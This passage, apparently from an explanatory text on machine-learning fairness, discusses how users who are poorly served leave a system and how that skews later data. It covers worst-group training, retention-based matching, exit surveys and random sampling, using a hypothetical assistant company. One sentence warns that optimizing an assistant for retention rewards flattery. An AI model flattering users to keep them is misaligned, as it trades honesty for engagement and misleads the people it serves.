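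Under the departure rule that Hashimoto and colleagues use, any small imbalance grows. Once the second group makes up a tenth of users, the system chooses −0.8. That group's dissatisfaction has risen to 3.24, while the average across all users has fallen from 1 to 0.36. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) describes a similar loop for systems that classify people, in which a group that the system misclassifies more often loses more members and the gap widens.

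People who get a worse deal don't always leave. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) tracked drivers on an online platform and counted them as gone if they received no new reviews. New drivers were more likely to leave than established ones, but there was no evidence that new minority drivers left more often than other new drivers. Minority drivers in general were slightly more likely to stay. People may stay because they have no good alternative, so a low departure rate doesn't show that a group is well served.

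Hashimoto and colleagues propose training the system to limit how much it harms the worst-served group above a certain size. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to the group, because the method gives extra weight to any users who are very dissatisfied. When they tested it on text autocomplete with crowd workers, it increased minority users' satisfaction. But the method needs data from the group, so it has to start before most of the group has left.

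A company can also make keeping users an explicit goal. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) does this for platforms that match people with each other, where popular users tend to get most of the matches and unpopular ones leave. On simulated data and data from a large dating platform, its method kept significantly more users than methods that maximized matches or fairness. For an assistant, this goal is risky because people may also return to one that flatters them.

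Neither method shows what people wanted if they have left or never joined. In the example, the company can see from its accounts that 289 users have left. That count is a start, but like a count of absent bidders, it doesn't show what they wanted.

An exit survey asks them directly. Of the 289 people who left, 175 (61 percent) wanted short answers. If 10 percent of each group replied, short answers would be the most common request. But people who want short answers may also be the least willing to fill in surveys. If only 2 percent of them replied, compared with 10 percent of the others, they would make up 23 percent of the responses. Respondents also have to imagine an assistant they have never tried, and the survey misses people who never signed up.

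Inviting users at random costs more but is more informative. The company could pick 100 of the original 1,000 users at random, whether or not they still use the assistant, and pay them to try both kinds of answer. About 20 would prefer short answers, and the typical error would be 4 percentage points. The company could also invite people who have never used the product. Some people will decline, and those who accept may be unusually patient or short of money, so the company should compare the two groups as far as its records allow.

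Whether more exploration helps therefore depends on when it happens and who takes part. Trying short replies in the first month would have reached all 200 people who wanted them, and probably kept many of them. After three months, the same trial would mostly reach people who don't want short replies, and some of them might leave too.
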